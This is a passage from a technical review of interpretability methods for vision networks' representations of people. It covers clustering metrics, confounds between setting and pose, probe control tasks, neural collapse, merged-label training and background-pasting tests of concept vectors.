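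AMI can be low even when the clusters follow a label perfectly. Suppose a network separates crouching from standing perfectly but also splits each pose into four equal groups by distance. The cluster still determines the pose, so I is 1 bit, but the eight clusters have an uncertainty of 3 bits and the AMI is only about 0.5. It therefore helps to report the unadjusted score as well, or to check what share of each cluster has each label.

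### A setting cluster that looks like a pose cluster

The harder problem is that an AMI well above zero may have nothing to do with the cue in the label. Take 200 pictures of people, half of them on water and half on land:

| Setting | Crouching | Standing |
|---|---|---|
| Water | 80 | 20 |
| Land | 20 | 80 |

Suppose a network ignores bodies and clusters these pictures by setting. In one cluster, 80 per cent of the people are crouching, and in the other, 20 per cent are. The mutual information between cluster and pose is 0.28 bits, and the AMI is also about 0.28. Anyone who had labelled only pose would conclude that the network is moderately sensitive to it. A significance test wouldn't reveal the mistake, because the clusters are associated with pose far more strongly than chance could explain.

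Comparing poses within one setting shows that the network clustered by setting, not pose. All 100 water pictures are in the same cluster, whether the person is crouching or standing, so the cluster carries no information about pose among them. The same is true on land. If the network had clustered by pose and ignored the setting, the 80 crouching people on water would be in one cluster and the 20 standing in the other, and cluster and pose would agree perfectly within each setting.

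Comparing poses within a setting works only if the setting labels are specific enough. A "water" label might cover both surfers at sea and people standing by a swimming pool, so the crouching and standing people would differ in their surroundings as well as their pose. Labeling sea and pool separately helps, as does matching pictures by whether they contain a surfboard, but each added criterion leaves fewer pictures to compare. A set of 500 people may include only a handful of surfers without a board.

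### What a probe could learn by itself

The same confounding affects probes. In the example above, a probe that uses only the setting can predict "crouching" for every water picture and "standing" for every land picture, and be right for 160 of the 200, or 80 per cent. This looks like a success because always predicting one pose would get 50 per cent. Keeping 20 pictures from each cell of the table removes the confounding, since a probe that uses only the setting then gets 50 per cent, but it discards 120 of the 200 pictures.

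A powerful probe can also learn a task largely by memorising. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured this on ELMo, a language model. Their probes read parts of speech, such as noun or verb, from the model's vectors. For the control task, they gave each distinct word one of the 45 part-of-speech tags at random, and the word kept that tag wherever it appeared. A probe can do well on this task only by recognising words and memorising their arbitrary tags. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task:

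| Probe | Parts of speech | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The larger probe gains 0.1 points on the real task and over 20 on the meaningless one. Selectivity can also change the comparison between layers. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2 against 96.6 per cent), but its selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0). The first layer's higher accuracy may only mean that it makes individual words easier to recognise.

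This control works for text because words recur, but photographs mostly don't. If each photograph gets a random pose label, no probe can predict the labels of new photographs, so every probe scores near chance on the control. The random label has to be tied to something that recurs across pictures, and for pictures of people the obvious candidate is the setting.

*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) has two controls that would fit, although it also concerns language models. Its probes predict whether an internal state from a chain of reasoning will lead to a successful answer. Early states lead to successful answers more often, so a probe could score well from the state's position in the chain alone. One control gives all the states at a position the same random label. The other keeps the real labels but shuffles them among the states at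 each position.

For images of people, the second control would shuffle the pose labels within each setting. After shuffling, 80 of the 100 water pictures still have the label "crouching", but the labels no longer depend on the person's pose. A probe trained on the shuffled labels can still reach about 80 per cent accuracy by using the setting. If the probe trained on the real labels also reaches 80 per cent, its accuracy is not evidence that the network encodes pose. If it reaches 92 per cent, about 12 points come from something that differs between crouching and standing people in the same setting.

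Low selectivity can have more than one cause, however. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a probe that scored 74.5 per cent on random tags, only 19.8 points below its score on the real ones. Yet other tests suggested that it was the most selective of the probes compared. The paper questions the assumption that success on a random task must come from the probe alone. If a network represents words very clearly, a probe can easily learn a random tag for each word. Similarly, if a vision network represented settings very clearly, a probe could easily learn a random label for each setting.

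Some cues are angles or sizes, so their probes are scored by error and there is no accuracy to subtract. *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021) uses 1 − (probe error / control error) instead, where the control error is the average over ten random shuffles of the target values. If a probe predicts which way people are facing with an average error of 12 degrees, and the control error is 40 degrees, the score is 0.7. The control error is a baseline for guessing. Shuffling values across all images doesn't remove setting as a confounder, so the values should again be shuffled within each setting.

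### Pose and activity

Early studies first grouped people by pose, then looked for those groups in networks. *Actions and Attributes from Wholes and Parts* (Gkioxari, Girshick and Malik, 2014) divided the body into head, torso and legs, and grouped people by the arrangement of the marked points on each part. The clustering took people in random order, adding each one to an existing group if their points were close enough to its centre and otherwise starting a new group. This produced 13 kinds of head, 11 of torso and 6 of legs, including sitting and standing legs.

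For each of the 30 groups, the researchers took the 100 people closest to the centre and trained a linear classifier to find that arrangement, using activations from the fifth layer of a network trained on ImageNet. Each classifier is a concept vector for a body part in a pose, spread over an 8 × 8 window of 256 channels. A detection counted as correct if its overlap with the part's true box reached a chosen threshold. At a threshold of 0.2, average precision was 55.2 per cent for heads, 42.1 for torsos and 34.9 for legs. This scoring doesn't check pose, so the figure for legs measures only how well the classifiers found legs. Measuring whether they told sitting legs from standing ones would need a separate count.

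Gkioxari and colleagues then fed crops of the detected parts, along with the whole person, into a network that recognised ten actions. With an eight-layer network, the parts raised mean average precision from 70.5 to 73.6 per cent. The gains were very uneven:

| Action | Whole person | With parts |
|---|---|---|
| Taking a photo | 52.9% | 61.0% |
| Phoning | 47.4% | 54.5% |
| Reading | 42.2% | 48.9% |
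| Riding a horse | 94.3% | 95.0% |
| Riding a bike | 94.9% | 95.3% |

This does not establish that pose identifies someone on the phone while the horse identifies a rider. A crop of the head also enlarges the phone held against it, so the gain could come from the object. On the validation pictures, cutting the person's box into top, middle and bottom thirds raised the score from 68.2 to 70.7, and using pose-based parts raised it to 71.5. Most of the benefit therefore came from looking at the person in closer detail, which further weakens the case for pose. With a 16-layer network, parts added only 1.7 points on the test pictures, and features from the whole picture, including the scene, added another 1.9.

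An activity label is a poor test of pose because it can also reflect other cues. Sharma, Jurie and Schmid (2015), in *Expanded Parts Model for Semantic Description of Humans in Still Images*, note that people can recognise running and jumping in a photograph from the typical pose, but recognise tennis and swimming from pose, clothes and objects together.

Recent probes of pose have given mixed results. In *Leveraging Vision-Language Pre-training for Human Activity Recognition in Still Images* (2025), CLIP was the best of three networks at separating sitting from standing people, but its accuracy was only 65 per cent. The study used a small dataset, so the weak result may come from the probe rather than the network.

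How a researcher condenses a picture into one vector can matter more than the choice of network. *Do Foundation Models Know Geometry?* (2026) tested whether probes could predict the angle of a person's head from frozen networks, which the researchers did not train further. DINOv3 scored an R² (the share of the variation in the angles that the probe explains) of 0.61, DINOv2 scored 0.53, and SigLIP 2, which learned from pictures with text, scored 0.46. But when the probe could learn which patches to weight most, DINOv2's score rose to 0.89, and its score for the sideways tilt of the head rose from 0.05 to 0.78. The information was in the patches on the face, and the cruder way of combining patches had diluted it. Clustering the cruder vectors would probably have revealed no trace of head tilt.

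Qin and Isik (2025), in *Simple 3D Pose Features Support Human and Machine Social Scene Understanding*, ran the broadest comparison, with 351 image and video networks, including CLIP and self-supervised ones. They used three-second clips of two people. Each clip had human ratings of properties such as how large the scene looked and how much the people faced each other. They used a linear probe to predict the ratings from each network's best layer, and also predicted the ratings from the people's estimated 3D joint positions alone. The joint positions predicted how much the people faced each other better than 99 per cent of the networks did.

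Twelve numbers giving each person's position and facing direction worked nearly as well as all the joints. Adding them to the network vectors raised the average correlation with the facing ratings by 0.29, and with the ratings of scene size by 0.06. Apparently, the scene is much easier to read from most of these networks' vectors than the spatial relation between the people in it. The dataset is small. After removing clips for which the joint estimates failed, Qin and Isik had 177 for training and 47 for testing, and a correlation of 0.6 measured on 47 clips has a standard error of about 0.09.

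One of Qin and Isik's results is a reason to interpret failed probes cautiously. They took the joint positions from a network called 4D Humans, but when they applied their usual linear probe to condensed vectors from its internal layers, the network did worse than average on every rating. The network outputs the joint positions, so its layers must contain that information in some form, and the probe evidently failed to recover it.

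Qin and Isik also demonstrate a way to remove one cue before testing another. They predicted the joint positions from the twelve numbers with a linear model, subtracted the predictions, and tested what was left. The correlation with the facing ratings dropped to 0.08, so the rest of the body's pose added almost nothing. The same method could subtract everything in a person vector that setting labels can predict, so that a pose probe would have to use the remainder. This test is conservative because it also removes any pose information that correlates with the setting. However, a linear subtraction leaves behind any nonlinear information about the setting.

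Training a network specifically on people may improve how well it encodes pose but worsen how well it encodes activity. *Human-JEPA* (2026) reports the best scores for pose and identity among the networks it compares, using the same probe and training budget for each. But accuracy at naming actions in Kinetics, a large collection of video clips, fell to 51.8 per cent, from 54.7 in the network it started from. This is possibly because many of those actions are easier to recognise from objects and places, which a network specialised in people may represent less well, but the paper doesn't test this.

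How strongly a cue is encoded also depends on the layer. In *AttriBE*, Pal, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied three networks trained to recognise the same person in different pictures, using about 705,000 frames of 2,077 people. They trained a small network to estimate the mutual information between a layer's vectors and four attributes. Information about which way the body was turned peaked in the middle layers and then fell, in one network from about 0.75 to 0.4. In the same network, information about body mass index rose from about 0.6 to over 1.2. On a second dataset, information about body direction in one of the three networks rose all the way to the last layer, so the best layer for finding a cue may differ between datasets.

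The BMI result has a confounding problem like the one with water and land. Each person has a single BMI, so a network that gets better at telling people apart will also carry more information about BMI, even if it doesn't represent body shape at all. On the second dataset, Pal and colleagues gave each person a unique arbitrary number and estimated how much information the layers held about it. The estimates were between 4 and 6, compared with 2 to 2.5 for BMI, so the method can evidently pick up a number that has no visual meaning. A fairer control would shuffle the real BMI values among the people and check whether the score falls.

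The absolute values also need caution. Estimates near 6 nats are too high, because that dataset has 251 people and information about a person's identity can't exceed ln 251, or about 5.5 nats.

### Clothing

*StreetStyle* is the largest attempt to cluster people by what they wear. Matzen and colleagues downloaded over 100 million photographs from Instagram and used face and body detectors to cut out 14.5 million pictures of heads and torsos. The close crops remove most of the surroundings, so the clusters are more likely to reflect the person.

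They took a network trained on ImageNet and trained it further on the labelled pictures to predict 12 clothing attributes, including sleeve length, main colour and whether the person wore a hat or glasses. The layer before the output gives a vector of 1,024 numbers for each person. They scaled these vectors to the same length and used PCA to reduce each one to 165 numbers, which kept 90 per cent of the variance. Then they fitted a Gaussian mixture model with 400 components to the vectors for 5.4 million people. The resulting clusters had about 1,000 to 115,000 members each, with themes such as white printed T-shirts worn with glasses.

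Using 400 clusters was a compromise between fitting the data closely and keeping each cluster large, so 400 is not an estimate of how many clothing styles exist. The clusters average 13,500 people each, which is enough to make their means stable.

The network was also trained to separate images of people with and without glasses, so a cluster of people with glasses partly reflects the training labels. The clearest sign of this is that the clusters didn't separate eyeglasses from sunglasses, which are easy to tell apart but which the labels didn't distinguish.

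Some clusters, however, were narrower than any label. One consisted of people in yellow sports jerseys, concentrated in Bogotá during the 2014 World Cup, and another of people wearing the gele, a Nigerian head-tie, concentrated in Lagos. Combinations of labelled attributes, such as yellow with a particular neckline, might account for the jerseys. The network seems more likely to have retained the head-tie distinction from its ImageNet training, or learned it while learning to recognise hats in general. Clustering the same people with the original ImageNet network would show how much the clothing labels contributed.

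The accuracy of the attribute predictions also shows why a probe's score needs a baseline. The network was right about neckties for 97.9 per cent of the test pictures, but 95.6 per cent of the people weren't wearing one. Matzen and colleagues averaged the accuracy for people with neckties and the accuracy for people without them, and got 82.6 per cent. The same average for glasses was 94.5 per cent.

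### Setting and objects

The setting of a picture can predict things about a person that seem unrelated to it. In *Gender Artifacts in Visual Datasets*, Meister, Zhao and colleagues (2022) tested how well a classifier could predict whether people in COCO pictures would be described as male or female. They took the labels from captions, so the labels record how the caption writers perceived the person. They then removed parts of the pictures and trained a new classifier on each altered version. They scored each classifier by AUC, the chance that it ranks a random picture labelled "female" as more likely female than a random picture labelled "male", so guessing would score 50 per cent.

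| What the classifier received | AUC |
|---|---|
| Whole picture | 93.4% |
| Person only, without background | 92.7% |
| Background, person's exact outline covered | 79.6% |
| List of labelled objects in the picture | 75.4% |
| Person's outline only, as a white shape | 74.8% |
| Background, box around the person covered | 70.8% |
| 17 body points | 64.8% |
| Body points, centred and scaled to one size | 58.0% |
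| Size and position of the person's box | 58.0% |
| Average colour of the picture | 58.0% |

The average red, green and blue values of a picture are enough to predict a person's gender label better than chance. Meister and colleagues attribute this to the many pictures of men on grassy sports fields and of women up close. People labelled female filled 18 per cent of the picture on average, and people labelled male 13 per cent. The poses that a classifier rated most male were small and active, and those it rated most female were larger and standing still.

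These are the same cues that seem to define the COCO person clusters. A network that grouped people only by distance or sport would produce clusters with different shares of men and women, even if it represented nothing about gender. Comparing the clusters with gender labels would then show a clear association, much like the one for the crouching people in the water cluster.

Covering a person along their exact outline leaves their shape visible, and the outline alone is enough for an AUC of 74.8 per cent. That probably explains much of the difference between the two rows for covered people (79.6 and 70.8). Covering a rectangle is a better way to test what a network gets from the background, although even the rectangle's size reveals some information.

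As with the hidden faces in ImageNet, each altered version had its own newly trained classifier, so these figures show which cues COCO contains, not which ones a particular network encodes. To test a particular network, a researcher would keep it fixed, run it on intact pictures and train a probe on its person vectors. If the probe predicted perceived gender with an AUC of 75 per cent, it would only match the result from the list of objects, so the vectors might encode nothing relevant beyond the presence of objects such as skateboards and handbags.

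The object list could also serve as a baseline for pose. If surfboards and skateboards are common, a simple classifier given only the objects in each picture would predict crouching quite well. To show that a network represents pose, a probe on its vectors should score higher than both this classifier and the control with labels shuffled within each setting.

Networks trained to recognise people also keep some information about the circumstances of the photograph. *Dissecting Human Body Representations in Deep Networks Trained for Person Identification* (Metz, Hill and colleagues, 2025) analysed four networks trained on 1.9 million images of 4,788 people from nine databases. The networks' vectors encoded the person's gender, the camera's viewpoint and the database the picture came from. The database information might come from the place, the camera or the resolution, or from differences in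 the people or clothes each database contains. Separating these explanations would require images of the same people, in the same clothes, photographed under the conditions of more than one database.

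## Why groups remain inside a category that has a single label

MS COCO labels both a surfer and a skier as "person". A detector's classification loss would be just as low if the two had identical vectors, so the label does not reward the network for keeping them apart. This question mainly applies to detectors such as DETR and YOLOv5, since ImageNet classifiers have no general person label.

### How strongly a label pulls vectors together

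Research on neural collapse makes the groups even more surprising. In *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020) kept training classifiers long after they had stopped making mistakes on their training images. The vectors in the last layer before the output moved closer to the mean of their class. The class means became about equally far apart, and the networks came to choose the class whose mean was nearest to the image's vector.

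They trained 480 models, using three architectures and seven datasets that ranged from handwritten digits to ImageNet. Every class had the same number of pictures, and they used no augmentation (random changes to the training pictures, such as cropping or flipping). They measured collapse on the training pictures with

collapse = Tr(Σ_W Σ_B†) / C

where C is the number of classes. Σ_W describes how vectors vary around their own class mean, and Σ_B describes how the class means vary around the overall mean. The † marks a pseudo-inverse, which inverts Σ_B only in the directions where the class means differ, and Tr adds up the diagonal entries. If each vector is a single number, the formula is just the within-class variance divided by the between-class variance and by C.

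Suppose a layer places people at 9 and 11 and cars at −9 and −11. The class means are 10 and −10, the within-class variance is 1 and the between-class variance is 100, so the measure is (1/100)/2 = 0.005. After more training, the people move to 9.9 and 10.1 and the cars to −9.9 and −10.1, and the measure falls to 0.00005.

If the person vectors have almost completely collapsed, with every surfer at 9.9 on a line and every skier at 10.1, the two groups are still perfectly separate. Shrinking all the distances within a category by the same factor doesn't change the shape of its Ward tree, so clustering only the person vectors could find the same groups before and after.

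The measure also ignores variation within a category along directions in which the class means do not differ. For example, if surfers are at (10, 5), skiers at (10, −5) and cars at (−10, 0), the class means for people and cars differ only along the first axis, while the people differ only along the second. The measure is then exactly zero, although surfers and skiers are half as far apart as the two class means. With 80 categories, the class means can differ in at most 79 directions, so in a layer with 256 entries the measure ignores at least 177 directions.

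*BioCLIP 2* (2025) reports that a network trained to match pictures of organisms with their taxonomic names still represented differences in appearance within a species after extensive training. These differences lay in directions at right angles to the differences between species. The paper attributes this to the hierarchy in the names, which places some class targets closer together than others, whereas in neural collapse they are all equally far apart. A COCO detector has no hierarchical targets of this kind, so the result shows only that a trained network can keep both kinds of difference.

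Many networks never come close to full collapse. *Reducing Class-Wise Performance Disparity via Margin Regularization* (2026) reports that the ratio in the 2020 experiments was about 0.0001 for MNIST, the easiest dataset, but above 1 for ImageNet. It adds that strong augmentation, which most modern training includes, makes full collapse even harder to reach. *The Sign Code* (2026) trained simple feed-forward networks of many widths and depths for 80 epochs on SVHN, a collection of house-number digits, and the ratio stayed above 1 for most of them. The shorter training may be part of the reason, since Papyan and colleagues had trained other architectures on SVHN for 350 epochs. *Neural Collapse by Design* (2026) notes that collapse minimizes the standard loss when classes are balanced, but standard training doesn't enforce it.

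It is also unclear how far collapse extends to new pictures. Galanti and colleagues concluded in 2021 that it does carry over. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran, 2022) found that it failed on test pictures for a ResNet-18, a common image classifier, trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes. *Explaining Grokking and Information Bottleneck through Neural Collapse Emergence* (2025) proves that the gap between the within-class variance on training pictures and on the whole population is at most of order 1/√n, where n is the number of training pictures in the class. For a class with as many examples as "person" has in COCO, that bound would favour carry-over.

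Neural collapse describes a network's last layer, mostly on training pictures and with balanced classes. The person clusters come from COCO's validation pictures, and in DETR they come from the encoder, which is separated from the predicted labels by the whole decoder. Neural collapse therefore doesn't rule these clusters out, but it doesn't explain them either.

### Training on merged labels

A more direct test is to hide known labels from the network and check whether it separates the classes anyway. In *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?*, Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023) merged the ten classes of CIFAR-10 into five pairs by their position in the list, regardless of meaning. Aeroplanes and dogs shared one label, and cats and ships another. They trained a ResNet-18 on the five labels until it made no training errors, and confirmed that the collapse measure fell as the theory predicts.

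The average squared distances between the vectors of every two original classes show that, early in training, the vectors formed ten groups matching those classes. Pairs of classes that shared a label drew together later, but the groups were still visible after 1,000 epochs. Even at the end of training, the vectors of two dog images were closer on average than those of a dog and an aeroplane.

To measure how well the vectors still separated the original ten classes, they reduced the vectors to two dimensions with t-SNE and split each merged class into two with k-means. They then trained a linear classifier on the resulting ten groups and tested it on new pictures against the true classes. It scored over 93 per cent, about as well as a ResNet-18 trained on all ten labels. If the vectors had contained only the five merged labels, the classifier would have had to guess between the two classes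 in each pair and would have scored around 50 per cent.

Yang and colleagues told k-means to find two groups in each class and matched the groups to class names in whichever way gave the highest score. Although these choices helped, neither could have raised the score from 50 per cent to 93. But nobody knows how many groups to specify for a category such as "person".

The bigger problem for the comparison with people is that classes given the same label, such as aeroplanes and dogs, may look nothing alike. When Yang and colleagues trained on the 20 official superclasses of CIFAR-100, which group similar things, the original classes separated much less clearly than when they merged the same 100 classes at random. Bicycles and motorcycles mixed with each other but stayed apart from buses, pickup trucks and trains, and crabs mixed with lobsters. So a shared label seems to erase some distinctions,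 particularly between things that look alike. Surfers and skiers have similar bodies but very different surroundings, so they could either mix or stay apart.

The result also depends on the network. DenseNet-121 gave the same kind of result as ResNet-18, but a VGG network didn't separate the members of a pair even early in training. Yang and colleagues have no explanation for this difference. Some learning rates and weight-decay settings also gave stronger groups than others.

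Huh, Agrawal and Efros (2016), in *What makes ImageNet good for transfer learning?*, trained AlexNet on 127 broad categories made by merging ImageNet's original 1,000 according to a dictionary's hierarchy of meanings. They classified pictures by their nearest neighbours, using the fine labels that the network had never seen. Accuracy was only about 15 per cent lower than for a network trained on all 1,000 labels. A macaque's nearest neighbours could be other macaques even though training had never separated them from other monkeys. This result is stronger evidence of grouping than a successful probe would be, because the test uses distances, as the surfboard search did.

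Networks trained with fewer labels seem to lose more of the smaller groups within each category. *Weakly Supervised Representation Learning with Coarse Labels* (2020) trained a network on only 11 broad ImageNet categories and checked how often an image's nearest neighbour came from the same one of the 1,000 fine classes. This happened less often than the 42.8 per cent reached by a network trained without labels. *Extremely coarse learning objectives induce human-aligned representations in AI vision models* (2026) used only four categories, defined by the main directions of variation in an ordinary AlexNet. Along the two main directions of the new network's vectors, the four categories were separate, whereas they overlapped in the original network. The paper concludes that coarse training reorganises the representation rather than simply blurring the fine-grained one. But the comparison covers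 only two directions, so it can't show whether smaller groups survived in the others.

COCO's 80 labels fall between these cases in number, but they weren't made by merging finer labels, and one COCO photograph often contains several labelled objects.

### What could keep surfers and skiers apart

One possible reason is that images that look alike keep similar activations throughout the network. Two surfing photographs share blue water, white foam and a horizon, so they produce similar activations in the first layers. Later layers are continuous functions of those activations, so the photographs' activations will usually remain similar unless training pushes them apart. If this explanation is right, the groups should appear early in training, reflect the overall look of the image, including its background, and change little if the label set changes.

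The early appearance of the ten CIFAR-10 groups fits this explanation. Yang and colleagues also proved a version of it for a small network with one hidden layer, trained on data from four well-separated Gaussian clouds, with two clouds sharing each label. After training, two points from one cloud were much closer than two points from different clouds with the same label. But the proof covers only a limited number of training steps, so it doesn't show that such groups remain after collapse. The explanation also doesn't easily account for the VGG network, which was trained on the same pictures but formed no such groups.

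Alternatively, the groups may remain because the network needs the same cues for other tasks. A COCO detector has to find surfboards and skis, and features for them can also affect the person vectors. They can affect a LoCE directly, through negative weights on surfboard channels. The detector also has to draw a box around each person, and the size information this requires could contribute to the near and far groups. If this explanation is right, the groups should last as long as training includes those other tasks, and removing the "surfboard" label should weaken the surfing group.

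This could also explain the CIFAR-10 result. To tell "aeroplane or dog" from "cat or ship", a network has to distinguish dogs from cats and aeroplanes from ships. It probably learns one set of features for dogs and another for aeroplanes, then gives both the same label. For a natural category such as "bicycle or motorcycle", the network can rely on features the members share, like two wheels in line. The experiment with arbitrary pairs therefore can't separate the effect of similar inputs from the effect of the other labels.

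A detector can probably recognise most people by their heads and limbs. *Why Fine-grained Labels in Pretraining Benefit Generalization?* (2024) argues that a network trained only on broad labels can learn the common features of a class and miss the rarer features of its subclasses. If so, the "person" label alone would do little to create a group for surfers, and the group would have to come from the other labels.

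*Understanding the Impact of Label Granularity on CNN-based Image Classification* (2019) comes closest to testing whether other labels supply such features. It varied the number of broad classes in CIFAR-100 from 5 to 20 and measured how much training on fine labels instead improved accuracy on the broad classes. The benefit shrank as the number of broad classes rose, and was negligible beyond 15. The paper interprets this as a sign that telling more broad classes apart already requires most of the useful features. The support is indirect because the paper measured accuracy and didn't look for groups.

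Self-supervised networks have a simpler reason to keep images of people apart. Many that learn to match crops of the same photograph must also distinguish them from crops of other photographs, which rewards them for representing any difference between a surfer and a skier. The groups should then last through long training and into the final layers. When *Weakly Supervised Representation Learning with Coarse Labels* combined this objective with its 11 categories, the share of nearest neighbours from the right fine class rose from 42.8 to 51.4 per cent. So broad labels can help organise fine classes if something else keeps the images apart. This objective can't explain the groups in DETR or YOLOv5, because they were trained with labels.

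Finally, the layers that researchers examined may come too early, before the network has merged different kinds of person. If so, groups should weaken with depth. *Perturbation Analysis of Neural Collapse* (2022) proves, for a simplified model, that within-class variation falls from layer to layer and as training goes on. Parker, Onal and Stengel (2023), in *Neural Collapse in the Intermediate Hidden Layers of Classification Neural Networks*, measured this in real classifiers and found that collapse usually increased with depth, but that almost all of the fall in within-class variance happened in the shallower layers. If detectors behave similarly, groups found in their deep layers are still there after most of the merging has happened.

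Groups within a category can become easier to find even as its variance falls and its images move closer together. Suppose the variance among images of people is 100 units in an early layer, 4 of which come from the difference between surfers and skiers. If later layers remove 92 units that come from lighting and position, that difference rises from 4 to 50 per cent of the variance, so a clustering algorithm would find the two groups more easily.

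| Possible reason for the groups | Deeper layers | Longer training | Different labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar inputs stay close | Groups gradually weaken | Clear early, then fainter | Little effect |
| Other outputs need the same cues | Groups last while those outputs need them | Groups persist | Removing a related label weakens a group |
| Training rewards separating images | Groups last into the final layers | Groups persist | No effect, as there are no labels |
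| Early layers haven't merged the variants | Groups disappear | Merging becomes more complete | Easier labels allow earlier merging |

More than one of these explanations can be true of the same network, and some of their predictions overlap. For example, a group that fades in deeper layers is consistent with both similar inputs and unfinished merging. Changing the labels is the better way to test whether other outputs are responsible for the group.

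### Which predictions have been tested on people

Nearly all of this evidence comes from animals, vehicles and digits. For people, the closest result on network depth is the change in retrieval scores across the layers of DETR and ViT, which doesn't show whether the groups of surfers and skiers merged.

The only result on how the label set affects grouping in images of people comes from Huh and colleagues. They trained AlexNet on merged ImageNet labels, then trained it further to recognise people's actions in PASCAL photographs. Starting with 486 labels instead of the full 1,000 raised the score by 0.6 points, and starting with 753 or 918 also gave better results than 1,000. A network evidently doesn't need the finest object labels to be useful for recognising actions. But the further training used action labels, so the network could have learned to distinguish actions only at that stage.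 Merging ImageNet's categories also never gave all people the same label.

The sports clusters could result from other outputs or from similar inputs, because each sport has both its own labelled equipment and its own kind of surroundings.

CIFAR-100 allows a small test with its "people" superclass, which contains babies, boys, girls, men and women. Yang and colleagues trained on the CIFAR-100 superclasses but presented plots only for vehicles and invertebrates. Repeating the analysis for people would show whether training with a single label merges the five subclasses, although these differ by age and gender, not by activity.

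The collapse measure could be adapted to study activity. *Hypernym Bias* (2025) computes it for broader categories than the ones an ImageNet classifier trained on. A researcher could instead compute it for narrower ones, using only pictures of people and treating "surfing", "skiing" and "playing tennis" as the classes, then follow it through the layers and over training. If both this measure and the usual one for the 80 categories fell, images of people would be moving towards the mean for their activity as well as the mean for "person".

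Retraining a detector without one of its labels would directly test the role of the other outputs. A researcher could train several detectors on the same COCO pictures, leaving out the label "surfboard" for half of the detectors, and compare how distinct the surfing group is. All of them would have to start from random weights, because a network already trained on ImageNet might already separate surfers from other people. A third set, trained without an unrelated label such as "toaster", would show how much the groups vary for other reasons. If the surfing group became less distinct only in the detectors without "surfboard", the network had probably kept surfers apart partly because it was trained to detect their boards. If the group stayed the same, the sea, the wetsuits or the poses would be more likely reasons.

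## Whether the cues affect results: changed backgrounds and errors by group

A detector may group surfers separately from other people and still detect them just as reliably. Suppose each person's vector has two entries, one for body parts and one for the sea, so that surfers have (1, 1) and people indoors have (1, 0). One network uses only the body entry as its "person" score, and a second adds half the sea entry to it. Both networks have the same vectors, so they produce the same clusters, and a probe for the sea is always right in both. Removing the sea from a surfer's picture changes the vector to (1, 0). The first network's score stays at 1, while the second's drops from 1.5 to 1.

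This kind of test, called an intervention, compares a picture with an altered copy. This avoids comparing surfers with office workers, who differ in many ways. But the result is less reliable if the edit changes more than intended, for example if removing the sea also blurs the surfer's feet.

### Pasting people and objects onto new backgrounds

Schwalbe and colleagues pasted cut-out objects onto new backgrounds, using 20 concepts from PASCAL VOC, including "person", and 50 from ImageNetS50, a part of ImageNet with outlined objects.

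The simplest of their three kinds of background was a photograph from Places205, a collection covering 205 types of scene. The second was a patchwork of eight cells, each showing a piece of a background photograph. The cells were formed by choosing eight random points and grouping each pixel with the closest one. For the third, a text-to-image model called Würstchen generated 100 pictures for each of several categories, such as jungle, desert and outer space.

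To keep the concept itself out of the new backgrounds, the researchers discarded any background for which the concept was among an ImageNet classifier's top five predictions. This filter probably couldn't catch people, because ImageNet has no general category for them. The researchers also excluded crowded types of scene, but kept crosswalks and ski slopes, which often have people in them. If a vector correctly marks a pedestrian who was already in a crosswalk background, its IoU falls, because the true mask covers only the pasted person.

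The table shows some of the results for Net2Vec vectors fitted to ordinary photographs and tested on pasted ones. Each figure is the percentage change in IoU relative to arbitrary backgrounds, averaged across seven networks, using one late layer from each.

| Concept | Road | Field | Near water | Machinery room |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | −2.3 | +1.1 | −0.2 | −6.9 |
| Cat | +2.1 | −1.9 | −1.1 | −0.3 |
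| Horse | −0.1 | +8.0 | +2.9 | −15.1 |
| Train | −4.9 | +14.8 | +6.4 | −32.5 |
| Boat | −10.9 | +18.0 | +14.0 | −37.9 |

Road backgrounds lowered the IoU for 15 of the 20 PASCAL concepts and 40 of the 50 ImageNet concepts. Schwalbe and colleagues call this alarming, and their main example is wild animals on roads, which matter for automated driving. Their figures support the general trend better than this example. Street signs lost 9.7 per cent on roads, but elephants lost only 2.2 and red foxes 0.9, and wild boars gained 0.7. With averaged LoCEs, roads lowered the score for only 11 of the 20 PASCAL concepts.

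A background can also make a concept easier to mark even when it isn't the concept's usual setting. Boats gained more on fields than near water, possibly because objects pasted onto a plain field stand out. Cats gained 8.4 per cent indoors, while trains lost 22.8 per cent, which looks more like a learned association between cats and homes. Both effects could influence the vectors for surfers, since the sea is plain and typical of surfing.

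For people, Net2Vec's score varied little with the background, from 6.9 per cent lower in machinery rooms to 2.8 per cent higher in botanical gardens. On roads it fell by 2.3 per cent, while the score for averaged LoCEs rose by 1.9 per cent. Because there were only 20 test photographs per concept and some of the road backgrounds may contain pedestrians, these figures are not good evidence that roads make people harder or easier to find.

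Vectors for people unexpectedly did worse on the original photographs than on images where the people were pasted onto arbitrary backgrounds. The IoU was 6.3 per cent lower on the original backgrounds with Net2Vec, and 14.8 per cent lower with averaged LoCEs. With averaged LoCEs, only people, chairs and potted plants did worse on their original backgrounds, while the other 17 of the 20 PASCAL concepts did better. Pasting changes more than the background. People in photographs often hold, ride or sit on something, such as a surfboard, and cutting along their outline removes it. The cut also leaves a sharp edge that may make the boundary easier to detect.

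The researchers then fitted new vectors to the pasted pictures. These did better on changed backgrounds and lost little or nothing on ordinary photographs. A weakness that disappears with the new vectors probably came from the pictures used to fit the old ones, while one that remains may come from the network's own encoding. Schwalbe and colleagues name "person" among the concepts that improved most, but the tables they cite as evidence cover only the ImageNet concepts, which don't include people.

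The method takes little compute. One pasted version of each training picture worked about as well as 32, a single late layer showed the same trends as several, and the patchworks had no clear advantage over plain pasting.

These scores all measure how well a concept vector marks an object. The network doesn't use that vector to make its predictions, so a vector that fails on roads doesn't prove the detector fails there too. Schwalbe and colleagues leave open whether anyone could use these biases to construct pictures that the network itself gets wrong.

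### Clustering people without their backgrounds

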